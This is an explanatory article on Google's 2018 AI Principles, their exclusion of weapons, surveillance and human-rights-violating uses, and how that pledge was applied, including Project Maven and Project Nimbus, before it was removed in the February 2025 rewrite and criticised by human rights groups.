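# Google's human rights pledge in its 2018 AI Principles and the 2025 revision

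## The 2018 pledge and what it committed Google to

Google's AI Principles are the company's published statement of how it develops and uses artificial intelligence. Chief executive Sundar Pichai announced them on 7 June 2018, after a staff revolt over a contract with the US Department of Defense. The first version listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, the fourth being technologies at odds with international law and human rights. Google removed the list in February 2025. The revised text mentions international law and human rights only as something Google's oversight should align with. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google agreed that year to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

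### Project Maven and the staff protest

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, used machine learning to analyse drone footage. The military's 1,100 drones were collecting vast amounts of imagery, and the Pentagon wanted software to help analysts interpret it so that air strikes against the Islamic State would be more accurate. Google won a contract in September 2017. It worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, and according to The Intercept (2018) it did so to conceal its role. Many employees first heard of the project in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March.

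Google replied that its software only flagged images for human review and was not "offensive" in nature. This was a weak defence because some drones rely on exactly this sort of analysis to pick out human targets for missiles, as Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) pointed out in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*. By May, nearly 4,000 employees had signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against military work, and about a dozen were resigning (Gizmodo, 2018). Some of those who left thought that people, not algorithms, should answer for potentially lethal work, while others had lost patience with executives who they felt no longer listened. By June, the petition had more than 4,000 signatures, according to Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*.

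On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Executives had described it as a $9 million deal, but according to The Intercept, the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Greene's announcement was narrower than the petition because Google did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts, and its cloud business still wanted the Pentagon as a customer. When Pichai published the principles six days later, he needed to calm the staff while leaving room for Pentagon work, and the wording seems to reflect both aims.

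### The text of June 2018

The document has two parts. The first sets out seven objectives that Google would weigh when assessing AI applications: social benefit, avoidance of unfair bias, safety, accountability, privacy, scientific excellence, and availability for uses that fit the other principles. Its central rule, the benefit-risk test, was that Google would proceed where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.

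The seventh objective deals with technologies that people can use well or badly. Google promised to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications." In doing so, it would consider the technology's main purpose and likely use (including how easily someone could adapt it to do harm), whether others already offered something similar, and how large the effects would be. It would also consider its own role, since it is less involved when it supplies a general-purpose tool than when it builds a custom system for one customer.

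The second part has the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". It opens with a flat undertaking, "we will not design or deploy AI", and then gives four areas:

1. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Where Google saw a material risk, it would proceed only if it believed that the benefits were substantially greater, and it would add safety constraints.
2. Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to help directly in injuring them.
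3. Technologies for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", whether they gather the information or use it.
4. "Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The first entry is barely an exclusion, because it repeats the first objective's benefit-risk test, with Google as the judge, and adds only safety constraints. The list was worth having because the other three entries rule out any application they cover, however large its benefits.

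Pichai called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". He said Google was not developing AI for use in weapons but would keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, search and rescue, and healthcare for veterans. It would also look for more work of this kind.

Pichai's post mentioned a general willingness to adapt as the company learned, but it didn't warn that the list itself might change. A later web version of Google's *AI Principles* added that warning after the four entries: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." The same sentence appears in the progress report that Google (2023) issued on the principles. It gave readers notice, but strictly speaking it changed nothing, since the 2018 text had never named a procedure for amending the list or anyone whose consent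 Google would need.

### International human rights law and companies

The human rights clause takes its content from a body of law that mostly does not apply to Google. International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect and protect rights such as life, privacy and free expression. Its core texts are the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the two covenants of 1966 that turned the declaration into treaty law. These treaties bind the states that join them. Each state must then protect people from abuse by companies, usually by passing and enforcing laws, so a company answers to national law and only indirectly to the treaties. There are exceptions, such as the law of armed conflict, which also binds private actors, but according to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions about the Guiding Principles on Business and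 Human Rights* (2014), human rights treaty obligations generally fall on states alone.

This arrangement fails where national law is weak or where the government itself commits the abuse. To help address this, the UN Human Rights Council in 2011 endorsed the UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Harvard professor John Ruggie had developed over six years of research and consultation. Under the principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, over and above obeying local law. The term is "responsibility" rather than "duty" because the principles are not binding, and they expressly create no new obligations in international law. A company that ignores them may lose staff, investors or customers, and may break some national law, but the principles themselves carry no penalty.

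It is still fairly exact. The rights include, at a minimum, those in the Universal Declaration and the two covenants, together with core labour rights. A company is responsible for harm it causes or helps to cause, and it should also try to prevent harm directly linked to its products through a business partner, including a government customer, even if the company did not contribute to that harm.

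Human rights due diligence is the process by which a company identifies, prevents and accounts for its effects on human rights. The company works out who might suffer from a product or a sale, preferably before it signs anything, and consults those people where it can. It acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked, and tells the public how it is dealing with the problem. It repeats this process because customers and countries change. If a customer is using the product to abuse people, the company should use its leverage to stop the abuse. If it has no leverage and cannot gain any, it should consider ending the relationship, after considering whom that would hurt.

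### Reading the human rights clause

The human rights clause is narrower than that standard because it applies only when a technology's "purpose" is objectionable, even if its effects are. But much of what a cloud company sells has no particular purpose. A storage service or an image classifier does what the customer wants, and a customer who misuses it does not change what it is for. The neighbouring entries are worded more loosely. The weapons entry covers "principal purpose or implementation", so how someone uses a technology can count as well as why it exists. The surveillance entry applies to gathering or using information.

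The clause can also be read more broadly. Google pledged not to "deploy" AI in the excluded areas, as well as not to design it, so the relevant purpose could be that of the particular deployment, including the customer's purpose. The clause might then cover a standard product sold to a government that had announced an abusive plan for it. The text does not settle which reading is right, but a second post on the same day fits the narrow reading better. In it, Google told its cloud customers that it "can not control all downstream uses of our technology". Even the broader reading requires a purpose that Google knows about when it makes the sale, so it offers little help if the customer hides its purpose or forms it later.

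The phrase "widely accepted" is also hard to apply, because Google named no treaty and no judge to decide which principles qualify. It could have named the Universal Declaration and the covenants, as Ruggie did. Every state has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and by the United Nations' count in 2014 four-fifths had ratified four or more, so hardly any government would openly dispute much of their core content. But an AI company's security contracts tend to involve principles that governments do dispute. Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who organised an academics' letter against Maven, told Bloomberg that states still contest the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance. A former Google employee went further in an interview with the Internet Health Report (2022), saying that no treaties or common rules on surveillance exist at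 all. That is too strong, because the covenant on civil and political rights protects privacy, but a product manager cannot work out from a general right to privacy which surveillance contract to turn down. Asaro and the former employee were criticising the surveillance entry, but their objection also applies to the human rights clause whenever a government can reply that the principle it is accused of breaking is not widely accepted.

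Google planned an internal review board to apply the clause, according to a person familiar with the company who spoke to Bloomberg. The published text does not provide for outside review or for publishing decisions. It also gives people harmed by a Google product no way to complain or obtain a remedy. The fourth objective mentions "feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", but these are features that Google would design into its AI systems and do not apply to its choice of customers.

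In a hypothetical case, Google sells a general cloud service, with storage, search and image recognition, to a police force that wants to digitise its case files. Two years later the force uses the service to track dissidents by matching faces in protest footage against identity photographs. The human rights clause did not prevent the sale, and on the narrow reading it does not prevent Google from continuing to supply the service, which is still an ordinary cloud service. The weapons entry is irrelevant. The surveillance entry might apply if Google accepts that the tracking violates an internationally accepted norm and that renting out a general service counts as deploying AI for it. Google might have caught the danger at the outset through the benefit-risk test, had anyone foreseen it. But Google would have weighed the danger against the benefits of efficient policing, and the fact that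 it was supplying a general-purpose tool, of a kind that competitors also sell, would probably have counted in favour of the sale.

The UN Guiding Principles call for much more from Google in the same contract. Google would look into the force's record before signing, perhaps write limits into the contract, and keep checking afterwards. Once it learned of the tracking, it could not use the service's intended purpose as an excuse, because the harm is directly linked to its product. It would have to press the force to stop, and consider withdrawing if the force refused. If Google's own conduct had contributed to the abuse, for example because its engineers had tuned the face matching, it should also help remedy the harm to the people affected.

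The human rights clause would have applied if the police had instead commissioned a tool to identify and punish people who attend opposition rallies. The technology's purpose would then have been to violate human rights, and Google would have had to refuse the project whatever its benefits. The clause was therefore a real limit, but mainly on projects whose sponsors were open about their aims.

### The criticism of 2018

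Critics mostly complained that the pledge was vague, and hardly any wished that Google had stayed silent. Fortune (2018) found it unclear which weapons have injury as their "principal purpose", and Miles Brundage, then an AI policy researcher at Oxford, pointed out that a ban on injury to people leaves room for cyberattacks and for autonomous weapons aimed at buildings. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the pledge, according to the Arms Control Association. Employees who spoke to Bloomberg described a lukewarm reception inside Google, though one who had signed the petition was glad that the company had finally addressed the issue.

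The closest reading of the principles by a human rights organisation is *Google*, by ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression. ARTICLE 19 welcomed the principles as a good effort and hoped that other companies would follow. It also welcomed the human rights clause "in principle", but doubted that the clause had a concrete meaning, because police can use the same technology in ways that are more or less compatible with human rights. It argued that a promise not to build surveillance technology misses much of the problem, because companies often collect data for other reasons and the authorities then compel them to hand it over. This argument applies directly to the invented police force.

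ARTICLE 19 asked Google to refer precisely to the international standards on expression and privacy, apply them in the same way in every country, bring civil society into the discussion, and collect case studies of its own AI where human rights were at risk. The 2018 text is weak on the second request. Under the first objective, Google promised to continue respecting the "cultural, social, and legal norms in the countries where we operate", but some countries' legal norms violate those rights.

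*Google's new principles on AI need to be better*, an article by academics in The Conversation, called the principles an important start and credited Google with recognising bias and threats to privacy. Its main objection was to the benefit-risk test. It argued that a company may not develop an AI system that benefits many people at the expense of the human rights of a few, so weighing total benefits against total risks is the wrong procedure. This needs some qualification, because human rights law lets states restrict certain rights, including privacy and expression, for good reasons and in proportion. However, the state must justify the restriction of each right, and a large benefit to other people is not enough by itself. The UN standard is close to the article's view, since it does not allow a company to offset its failure to respect rights with good works elsewhere. The article also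 observed that existing standards cover the effects of a company's actions as well as their purpose. It called on Google to add human rights impact assessments, independent oversight, and a way for injured people to bring a claim.

In *Why Project Maven Is the Litmus Test For Google's New Principles*, a commentary for Common Dreams, Amnesty International researcher Abdul Rahim (2018) acknowledged that the principles go some way towards addressing the risks of AI, but asked who decides what is "widely accepted" under the human rights clause. US drone strikes had drawn credible allegations of unlawful killing. Abdul Rahim argued that if Google thought Maven broke its principles on human rights grounds, it had no excuse for not cancelling the contract immediately, and that if it thought Maven complied, the principles must have fundamental loopholes.

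On the day it announced the principles, Google said it would not have bid for Maven had they existed earlier, according to Bloomberg. In the post to its cloud customers, Google said that it "honors its contracts" and would complete this one in a way consistent with the principles. Google explained the decision in that post as a refusal to support weapons and did not mention human rights. If the principles would have kept Google from bidding for the work, it is hard to see how another nine months of the same work could be consistent with them.

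## How the pledge was applied from 2018 to 2024

### Who decided

Google's staff and executives decided whether a project broke the AI Principles. By December 2018 Google had set up three groups to do this. A responsible innovation team, which included human rights specialists, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave technical advice, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. Google also planned an external advisory group, but the review structure it described three years later was entirely internal.

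According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the cloud business by then had two committees of its own, one for products and one for deals. The four senior executives on the deal committee all had to agree. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives, was above both committees. It ruled on disputed cases and set precedents.

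The deal committee examined only early-stage deals for custom AI that went beyond Google's "generally available products". A government apparently did not need the committee's approval to buy standard tools, so a police force with a bad record could have bought ordinary image recognition without the committee discussing that record. This matches the seventh objective's leniency towards general-purpose tools, but the danger of such a tool depends mostly on who buys it.

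Any team could ask for a review. Google said reviewers identified the relevant principles, estimated benefits and harms, consulted internal specialists and applied precedents, "similar to a case law process". They could approve a project, approve it with conditions or refuse it, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. Unlike courts, Google published only a handful of its decisions.

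In its annual reports, Google counted more than 100 reviews in the first six months, "hundreds" in 2022 and more than 500 in 2023. Most of the 2022 reviews ended in approval, provided that the team followed the reviewers' suggestions, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Google apparently never published how many reviews ended in refusal, and it left out the names of government customers and its reasoning on military deals. In 2023 it began making the reviews part of its general system for managing business risk. It organized its next report, *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), around a four-phase "lifecycle" for developing AI.

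The 2022 report gives more detail on the surveillance exclusion. Four years after the pledge, Google was still piloting a framework for deciding which surveillance violates "internationally accepted norms". It had worked with Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy, and settled on four minimum tests familiar to human rights lawyers: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Reviewers were to consider the end use, then the user, then safeguards, which included contract terms restricting features and later checks on whether the customer was using the technology as intended.

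The framework was a real improvement on the bare phrase, but Google gave only one example of its use, a satellite dataset of land cover called Dynamic World. In that case, it helped reviewers explain how the social benefit outweighed the potential for harm. This was the benefit-risk test again, although the exclusion was supposed to apply however large the benefits were. The result seems right, since nobody is likely to object to maps of forests and cropland, but the same reasoning could be used to justify a project that the exclusion ought to stop.

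### Projects that Google dropped or held back

In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract that could last ten years and be worth up to $10 billion. A spokesperson said Google "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles" and that some of the work was outside its government certifications, according to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. NDTV reported that Google did not elaborate on the possible conflict with the principles, and that its provisional certification covered only data that needed "moderate" security.

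JEDI is poor evidence that the principles led Google to turn down work, because Google also lacked certifications for the contract and may have had little chance of winning it anyway. Google added that it would have bid for parts of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. That is consistent with a genuine concern about the principles, since a sole supplier must provide whatever the customer orders, while one of several can leave certain tasks to the others, but it is just as consistent with the missing certifications. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded the $9 billion contract that replaced JEDI to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

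In 2018 Google's executive council backed a proposal from the cloud business not to sell a general-purpose face recognition API, which would have let customers build face recognition into their own software. Google gave up possible revenue and later released only a tightly limited tool for recognising celebrities. In 2019 its cloud product committee also declined to build a product that rates people's creditworthiness, and it reaffirmed the decision in 2020. After the deal committee had turned down many custom creditworthiness projects, Google paused all such work in its cloud business.

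Other decisions were milder. Google changed a research project on visual speech recognition (lip-reading) to spell out its benefits for disabled users and the model's limits. In 2022 it withheld Imagen, a model that generates images from text, partly because it reproduced social stereotypes. A year later, Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reported that reviewers had agreed on a way to offer image generation with testing and filters.

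The reviews changed what Google sold, but Google did not cite the human rights clause in any of these decisions. The committee rejected the credit product under the second objective, on unfair bias, and Google attributed the decision on face recognition to unresolved "technology and policy questions". Withholding face recognition from general sale does protect people from abusive surveillance, whatever the official reason. However, these decisions were about products, and most left room for a later release. They are weak evidence of what Google did when a powerful customer wanted services it already sold.

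### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon have supplied cloud and AI services to the Israeli government since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a seven-year contract worth $1.2 billion. The customers include the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service. The contract barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), a profile of a DeepMind engineer who campaigned against the deal.

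Before Google signed a contract to provide services to the Israeli government, company lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned executives that Israel might use the services in ways that helped to violate human rights, including in the West Bank. The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* draws on documents they prepared about four months before Google announced the deal. Google expected $525 million from Israel's Ministry of Defense between 2021 and 2028, and $208 million from the rest of the central government.

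Google also doubted that it could control how Israel would use the software. An internal report, the basis of The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), predicted that the company would have "very limited visibility" into that use. Google could not restrict what the government moved to the cloud, and customers could use the services for any purpose that did not violate the laws that applied to them. A second report noted that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

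In effect this was a lawful-use term, which lets a government customer use a product for any lawful purpose. The UN Guiding Principles, which Google says it follows, set a higher standard. Under the terms in the internal report, Google would have had little contractual ground to object to an abuse that Israeli law allowed. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that accepting such limits "flies against the whole idea of due diligence".

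BSR, the consultancy that later helped with the surveillance framework, had advised Google to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, check how customers were using its services, and write the AI Principles into the Nimbus contract. According to The New York Times, Google had withheld AI from such customers in other countries but did not do so in Israel, and the Israeli government did not add the principles to the contract. If it had agreed to add them, Israel would have been contractually bound to Google not to use Nimbus for weapons or surveillance.

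For years, Google has answered in almost the same words that Nimbus is for ordinary government work on its commercial cloud and is "not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work that bears on weapons or intelligence. It adds that the ministries agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that it checks such contracts against the AI Principles. The first claim may be literally true, since, according to the internal documents, classified work falls under a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, which Google would not comment on. But "directed at" describes Google's intent, and Google expected to know little about how Nimbus would actually be used.

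The claim about terms of service is weaker. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) pointed out that, according to an Israeli government overview of the contract, only "adjusted" terms apply. The finance ministry keeps those terms confidential. At a staff meeting in October 2024, an employee asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, how the company ensured that Nimbus was consistent with the AI Principles. Walker replied that everything on the public cloud was subject to the acceptable use policy and the terms of service. This did not answer the question, because those documents restrict customers, while the principles restricted Google. Google's own staff had also seen the acceptable use policy mainly as a ban on things like viruses and sexual imagery, and thought Israel was fairly unlikely to break it.

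Accounts conflict on whether Google can stop serving Israel. The documents seen by The New York Times include a right to suspend customers who violate the terms of service or the acceptable use policy. But when reporters asked in 2021 whether the companies could end the service, a finance ministry lawyer said that under the tender requirements "the answer is no". Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* quotes Google's later objection that a request for bids "does not reflect a final contract". That objection is reasonable, and publishing the final terms would settle whether Google can end the service.

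On the narrow reading of the human rights clause, Nimbus did not break it, because a general cloud service has no abusive purpose. The leaked documents date from before the award or soon after it, so they show what Google foresaw but not how Israel later used the service. In 2018 Google cited a lack of assurance that the work would fit its principles as a reason not to pursue the Pentagon's JEDI contract, but in 2021 it signed the Nimbus contract with Israel after its own staff had put similar doubts in writing.

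### The DeepMind letter

Nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed an internal letter dated 16 May 2024 objecting to military contracts. They made up about 5% of the laboratory's staff, according to TIME. They wrote that any involvement with the military or weapons makers went against the AI Principles, but said the letter was not about any particular conflict.

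The signatories called on DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a new body to keep such users out in future. At a staff meeting in June, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim answered that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers were bound by Google's terms. Four people told TIME that Google had met none of the demands by August.

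The letter overstated what the principles ruled out, since Pichai had said from the start that Google would keep working with armed forces. The staff had a stronger claim based on a promise DeepMind's leaders obtained when Google bought the laboratory in 2014, that nobody would use its technology for military or surveillance purposes. The leaders also hoped that an independent ethics board would oversee the technology's use, but the board met only once. Google's general AI Principles soon replaced it, and they were weaker than the 2014 promise because they allowed some military work.

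### The whistleblower complaint

A former Google employee has alleged that Google staff helped an Israeli military contractor with AI in July 2024, while the exclusions were in force. The former employee filed a confidential complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, in August 2025, six months after Google removed the exclusion list. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) made the complaint public on 1 February 2026.

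According to internal documents attached to the complaint, someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud support for help because Gemini, Google's AI model, sometimes failed to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and after several messages the customer reported that the problem had resolved itself. Google accepts that it answered the request.

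The complainant alleges that the name on the request matches an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complainant describes as a military contractor. The complainant also links the footage to operations in Gaza, without citing specific evidence, and argues that Google's help breached the exclusions on weapons and surveillance. Google had included its AI policies in federal filings, the complainant argues, and therefore misled investors and regulators by acting against them.

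Google denies any breach. It told The Washington Post that it had given standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for any meaningful use. The newspaper noted that Google's video analysis service charges 15 cents a minute for tracking objects after the first 1,000 minutes. At that price, $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage, but this is only a rough guide because the request concerned Gemini rather than that service. The exclusions also set no minimum amount of use. A stronger defense would be that answering a question about a general-purpose model is not the same as deploying AI for a weapon. But the task closely resembled Project Maven, which Google had said it would not have bid for under the principles.

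The investor theory offers a way to enforce a voluntary pledge. No law obliged Google to adopt the exclusions, but securities law forbids a company to mislead investors about important matters. One support request from a tiny account would probably not matter enough to investors unless it were part of a wider pattern. The complainant alleges one, describing Google's ethics reviews as "robust" in general but "the opposite" where Israel and Gaza were concerned. The SEC declined to comment. It does not publish complaints and is not required to investigate them, and no outcome appears to be public.

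### Whether the exclusions constrained Google

The evidence comes from two unrepresentative samples. Google chose which refusals to publicise, and the disputed cases became public through employees and leaked documents. The main effect of the exclusions may have been that sales teams never proposed weapons projects that were plainly ruled out, but such projects would not appear in either sample. Neither would military deals that the reviewers quietly approved.

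Public evidence suggests that the principles restrained Google most when it was deciding whether to build or release a new product, mainly through the objectives on fairness and safety. JEDI is the best candidate for a case where the exclusions restrained Google, but it had another reason to withdraw. Nimbus is stronger evidence that the exclusions did not restrain it, because Google went ahead even though its consultants had proposed specific limits and it had accepted similar limits elsewhere. Whether Google broke its pledge depends on the adjusted terms, any review of the contract under the AI Principles, and what the Israeli military did with the service. Google and the Israeli government have kept the terms and any review secret, and Google itself forecast that it would see very little of how the service was used.

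## The February 2025 rewrite and the reactions to it

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its AI Principles with a shorter text that has no exclusion list. Tiku and De Vynck reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the list had still been on the company's website the previous Thursday. James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, presented the new text in Google's *Responsible AI*. The post also covered an annual progress report and an updated safety framework, but it did not mention the deletion. Edward Markey and two other US senators complained about this omission in a letter of 19 February, which Senator Markey's office (2025) released. When reporters asked about weapons and surveillance, a Google spokesperson declined to answer specific questions and referred them to the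 post.

### The two texts compared

The new principles have three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment", and "Collaborative progress, together". Most of the 2018 text has some counterpart under them, but the weapons and surveillance entries have none.

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Google proceeds where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | The same test in almost the same words |
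| Overall harm | On the exclusion list, with an exception where benefits substantially outweigh risks | Testing, monitoring and safeguards to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | No mention |
| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention, apart from a general aim of promoting privacy |
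| International law and human rights | Google will not design or deploy technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback should align with them, and also with user goals and social responsibility |
| Abuse by customers | Google will work to limit it, and considers the technology's main purpose, among other factors | No separate promise |

The benefit-risk test matters more than it did in 2018, when a project had to pass it and also stay off the exclusion list. In the 2025 document, Google does not name anything it will not build or sell. The test, listed first under "Bold innovation", is the only rule for when Google should go ahead, and Google still weighs the benefits and risks itself.

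The revision kept the human rights phrase but changed what it applies to. In 2018 the phrase described technologies that Google would refuse to make. It is now third in a list of what the company's "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" should align with, after "user goals" and "social responsibility". Google did not say which of the three takes priority if they conflict.

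Some of the changes could help people whose rights are at risk. The new text mentions due diligence, which the 2018 text did not. The main weakness of the old clause was that it covered only a technology's purpose, and the new phrase drops that limit. The new text also applies throughout development and deployment, "from design to testing to deployment to iteration". Google also removed its awkward promise to respect the "legal norms" of every country where it operates.

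### A protest-surveillance contract under each text

In a hypothetical case, an interior ministry asks Google to build a system that compares faces in protest footage with the national register of identity photographs. The ministry says openly that it wants to identify people who attend peaceful opposition marches so the police can question them.

Under the 2018 text, Google's reviewers would have had to ask whether the system's purpose contravened widely accepted human rights principles, and whether the surveillance violated internationally accepted norms. Peaceful assembly is a right in both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the purpose fairly clearly contravenes those principles, and Google would have had to refuse.

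The European Court of Human Rights has decided a case close to the second question. Russian authorities used facial recognition against a man who had demonstrated alone in the Moscow underground. The court found that this violated his rights to private life and free expression (*Judgment concerning the Russian Federation*, 2023). In the full judgment, it added that identifying and arresting peaceful protesters in this way could deter people from speaking and assembling (*Case of Glukhin v. Russia*, 2023).

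The case becomes harder if the ministry wants to use the same system only to find people who commit violence at demonstrations. Cocito (2024) pointed out that the court in *Glukhin v. Russia* did not find facial recognition incompatible with fundamental rights as such. The police need detailed rules and adequate safeguards against arbitrary use. Google's reviewers would therefore have had to study the ministry's rules before applying either exclusion, and the 2018 text would not have definitely ruled out the system.

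Under the 2025 text, Google has to ask whether the system's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and what oversight, due diligence and feedback would be appropriate. Conscientious reviewers would probably still reject the ministry's first request, because frightening people away from peaceful marches is a serious harm, but the text does not require them to. They could approve the system on condition that an officer confirms each match, that Google assesses the ministry beforehand, and that people can report mistakes. These conditions would provide oversight, due diligence and feedback, but the ministry would still get its list of marchers. That outcome would align very well with the ministry's goals as the user, but it is hard to see how it would align with human rights.

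Manyika and Hassabis's post offers a better basis for refusing. They wrote that Google would focus on work that fits its mission and expertise, and would "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A system for questioning peaceful marchers is not consistent with those principles. If this promise is a separate condition, it rules out the first request, and it might also cover abuses that the 2018 clause missed, since it does not depend on a technology's purpose. However, the same sentence also describes "always evaluating specific work" by weighing benefits against risks, so Google may use that weighing to decide what is consistent. Google also left the promise out of the AI Principles themselves. The post's other safeguard, terms of use that forbid illegal use, would do little to stop a ministry that was obeying its own country's law.

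Where a legislature has acted, limits on the use of AI depend less on Google's own principles. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act bans live facial recognition in public places, with very narrow exceptions. Matching faces in recorded footage is legal but "high risk", and requires human oversight and technical documentation. The act does not cover military applications.

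### Google's reasons

Manyika and Hassabis began by describing how far AI had spread since 2018. They wrote that billions of people were using it and that it had become a general-purpose technology that countless organisations build on. This makes it harder for a supplier to know what its customers are doing, but the 2018 principles already made allowances for general-purpose tools. A project whose stated purpose is abusive is also no harder to recognise than it was before AI spread.

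They also pointed to common standards from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies. Google had based its progress report on the risk management framework of the US standards agency, NIST. Shared standards could in principle replace a company's private rules, with the advantage that the company could not rewrite them. But NIST's framework is a poor substitute for the exclusion list, because it is a voluntary method for managing risks and does not specify which projects a company should turn down.

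The remaining reason they gave was geopolitical competition for leadership in AI. They argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and called on companies and governments that share democratic values to create AI that "supports national security". This is a serious argument for dropping the weapons entry, since a democracy may need weapons to defend itself, but it does not explain why Google dropped the human rights clause. A government that respects human rights does not need technologies whose purpose is to violate them. The new principles also do not limit Google to democratic customers.

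In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, an interview at the AI Action Summit in Paris that month, Hassabis said, "Our values and our intent has not changed." He said circumstances had changed because many companies now offered capable models and "Western democratic values are under threat". He thought Google had a duty to help where it was "uniquely suited", for example in defending against cyber and biological attacks that use AI. Axios described the deleted section as a ban on military use, but that is too broad, because the section had never ruled out the cyber defence Hassabis mentioned.

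Hassabis told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. In 2018, he and more than 2,400 other people in AI had signed a pledge not to work on them, as Olson recalled in *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*. His own views may well not have changed, but he was asking the public to trust the company's committees and the "right people" in senior positions, and a written exclusion is most useful when those people leave or come under pressure.

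Commercial pressure probably mattered too. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was working with the weapons maker Anduril, and Anthropic was supplying its Claude models to US defence agencies through the defence contractor Palantir. Google's restrictions had made it an outlier among the leading developers, according to Tiku and De Vynck. William Fitzgerald, a former member of Google's policy team who helped organise the Maven protests, told Olson that the company had been under intense pressure for years to take on military contracts. Nextgov's *What Google’s return to defense AI means* (2025) quoted a person familiar with the decision, who said the technology and the business landscape had changed so much since 2018 that it was "time to turn the page on Maven once-and-for-all".

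### The objections

Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* objected that Google had promised to "align with" human rights without explaining how. It also presented the deletion as proof that voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law, because a company can abandon them at any time. Anna Bacciarelli, the group's senior AI researcher, made the same point in the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*, calling the decision "unilateral".

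Human Rights Watch admitted that nobody outside Google knew how closely the company had followed the old principles, but said workers could at least cite them. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* reports that workers did so in September 2022, when staff and Palestinian activists called on Google to leave Project Nimbus. Workers cited the principles again in the DeepMind letter of 2024. Neither protest ended a contract. Still, employees are in a stronger position when they can point to their company's own published rule than when they simply disagree with a business decision.

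Amnesty International was more concerned with what Google might now sell. In *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), its researcher Matt Mahmoudi listed mass surveillance, drones for "semi-automated signature strikes", and software that generates targets to speed up the decision to kill. A signature strike is an attack on people whose behaviour fits a pattern, though the attacker may not know who they are. Target-generation software would have been difficult to reconcile with the deleted ban on technology that directly facilitates injury. Mahmoudi called on Google to reverse the change and on states to pass binding rules.

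The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the old clause a "clear and bold commitment" and the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". Most critics in 2018 had judged the old clause more harshly. The centre based its argument on surveillance, citing China's use of facial recognition to monitor and control Uyghurs and Russia's use of it to arrest anti-government protesters. It also doubted that current AI models could reliably tell civilians from combatants or avoid excessive civilian harm, as the law of armed conflict requires. It accepted that Google wanted to stay competitive, but asked the company to justify the change and detail the safeguards that would replace the list.

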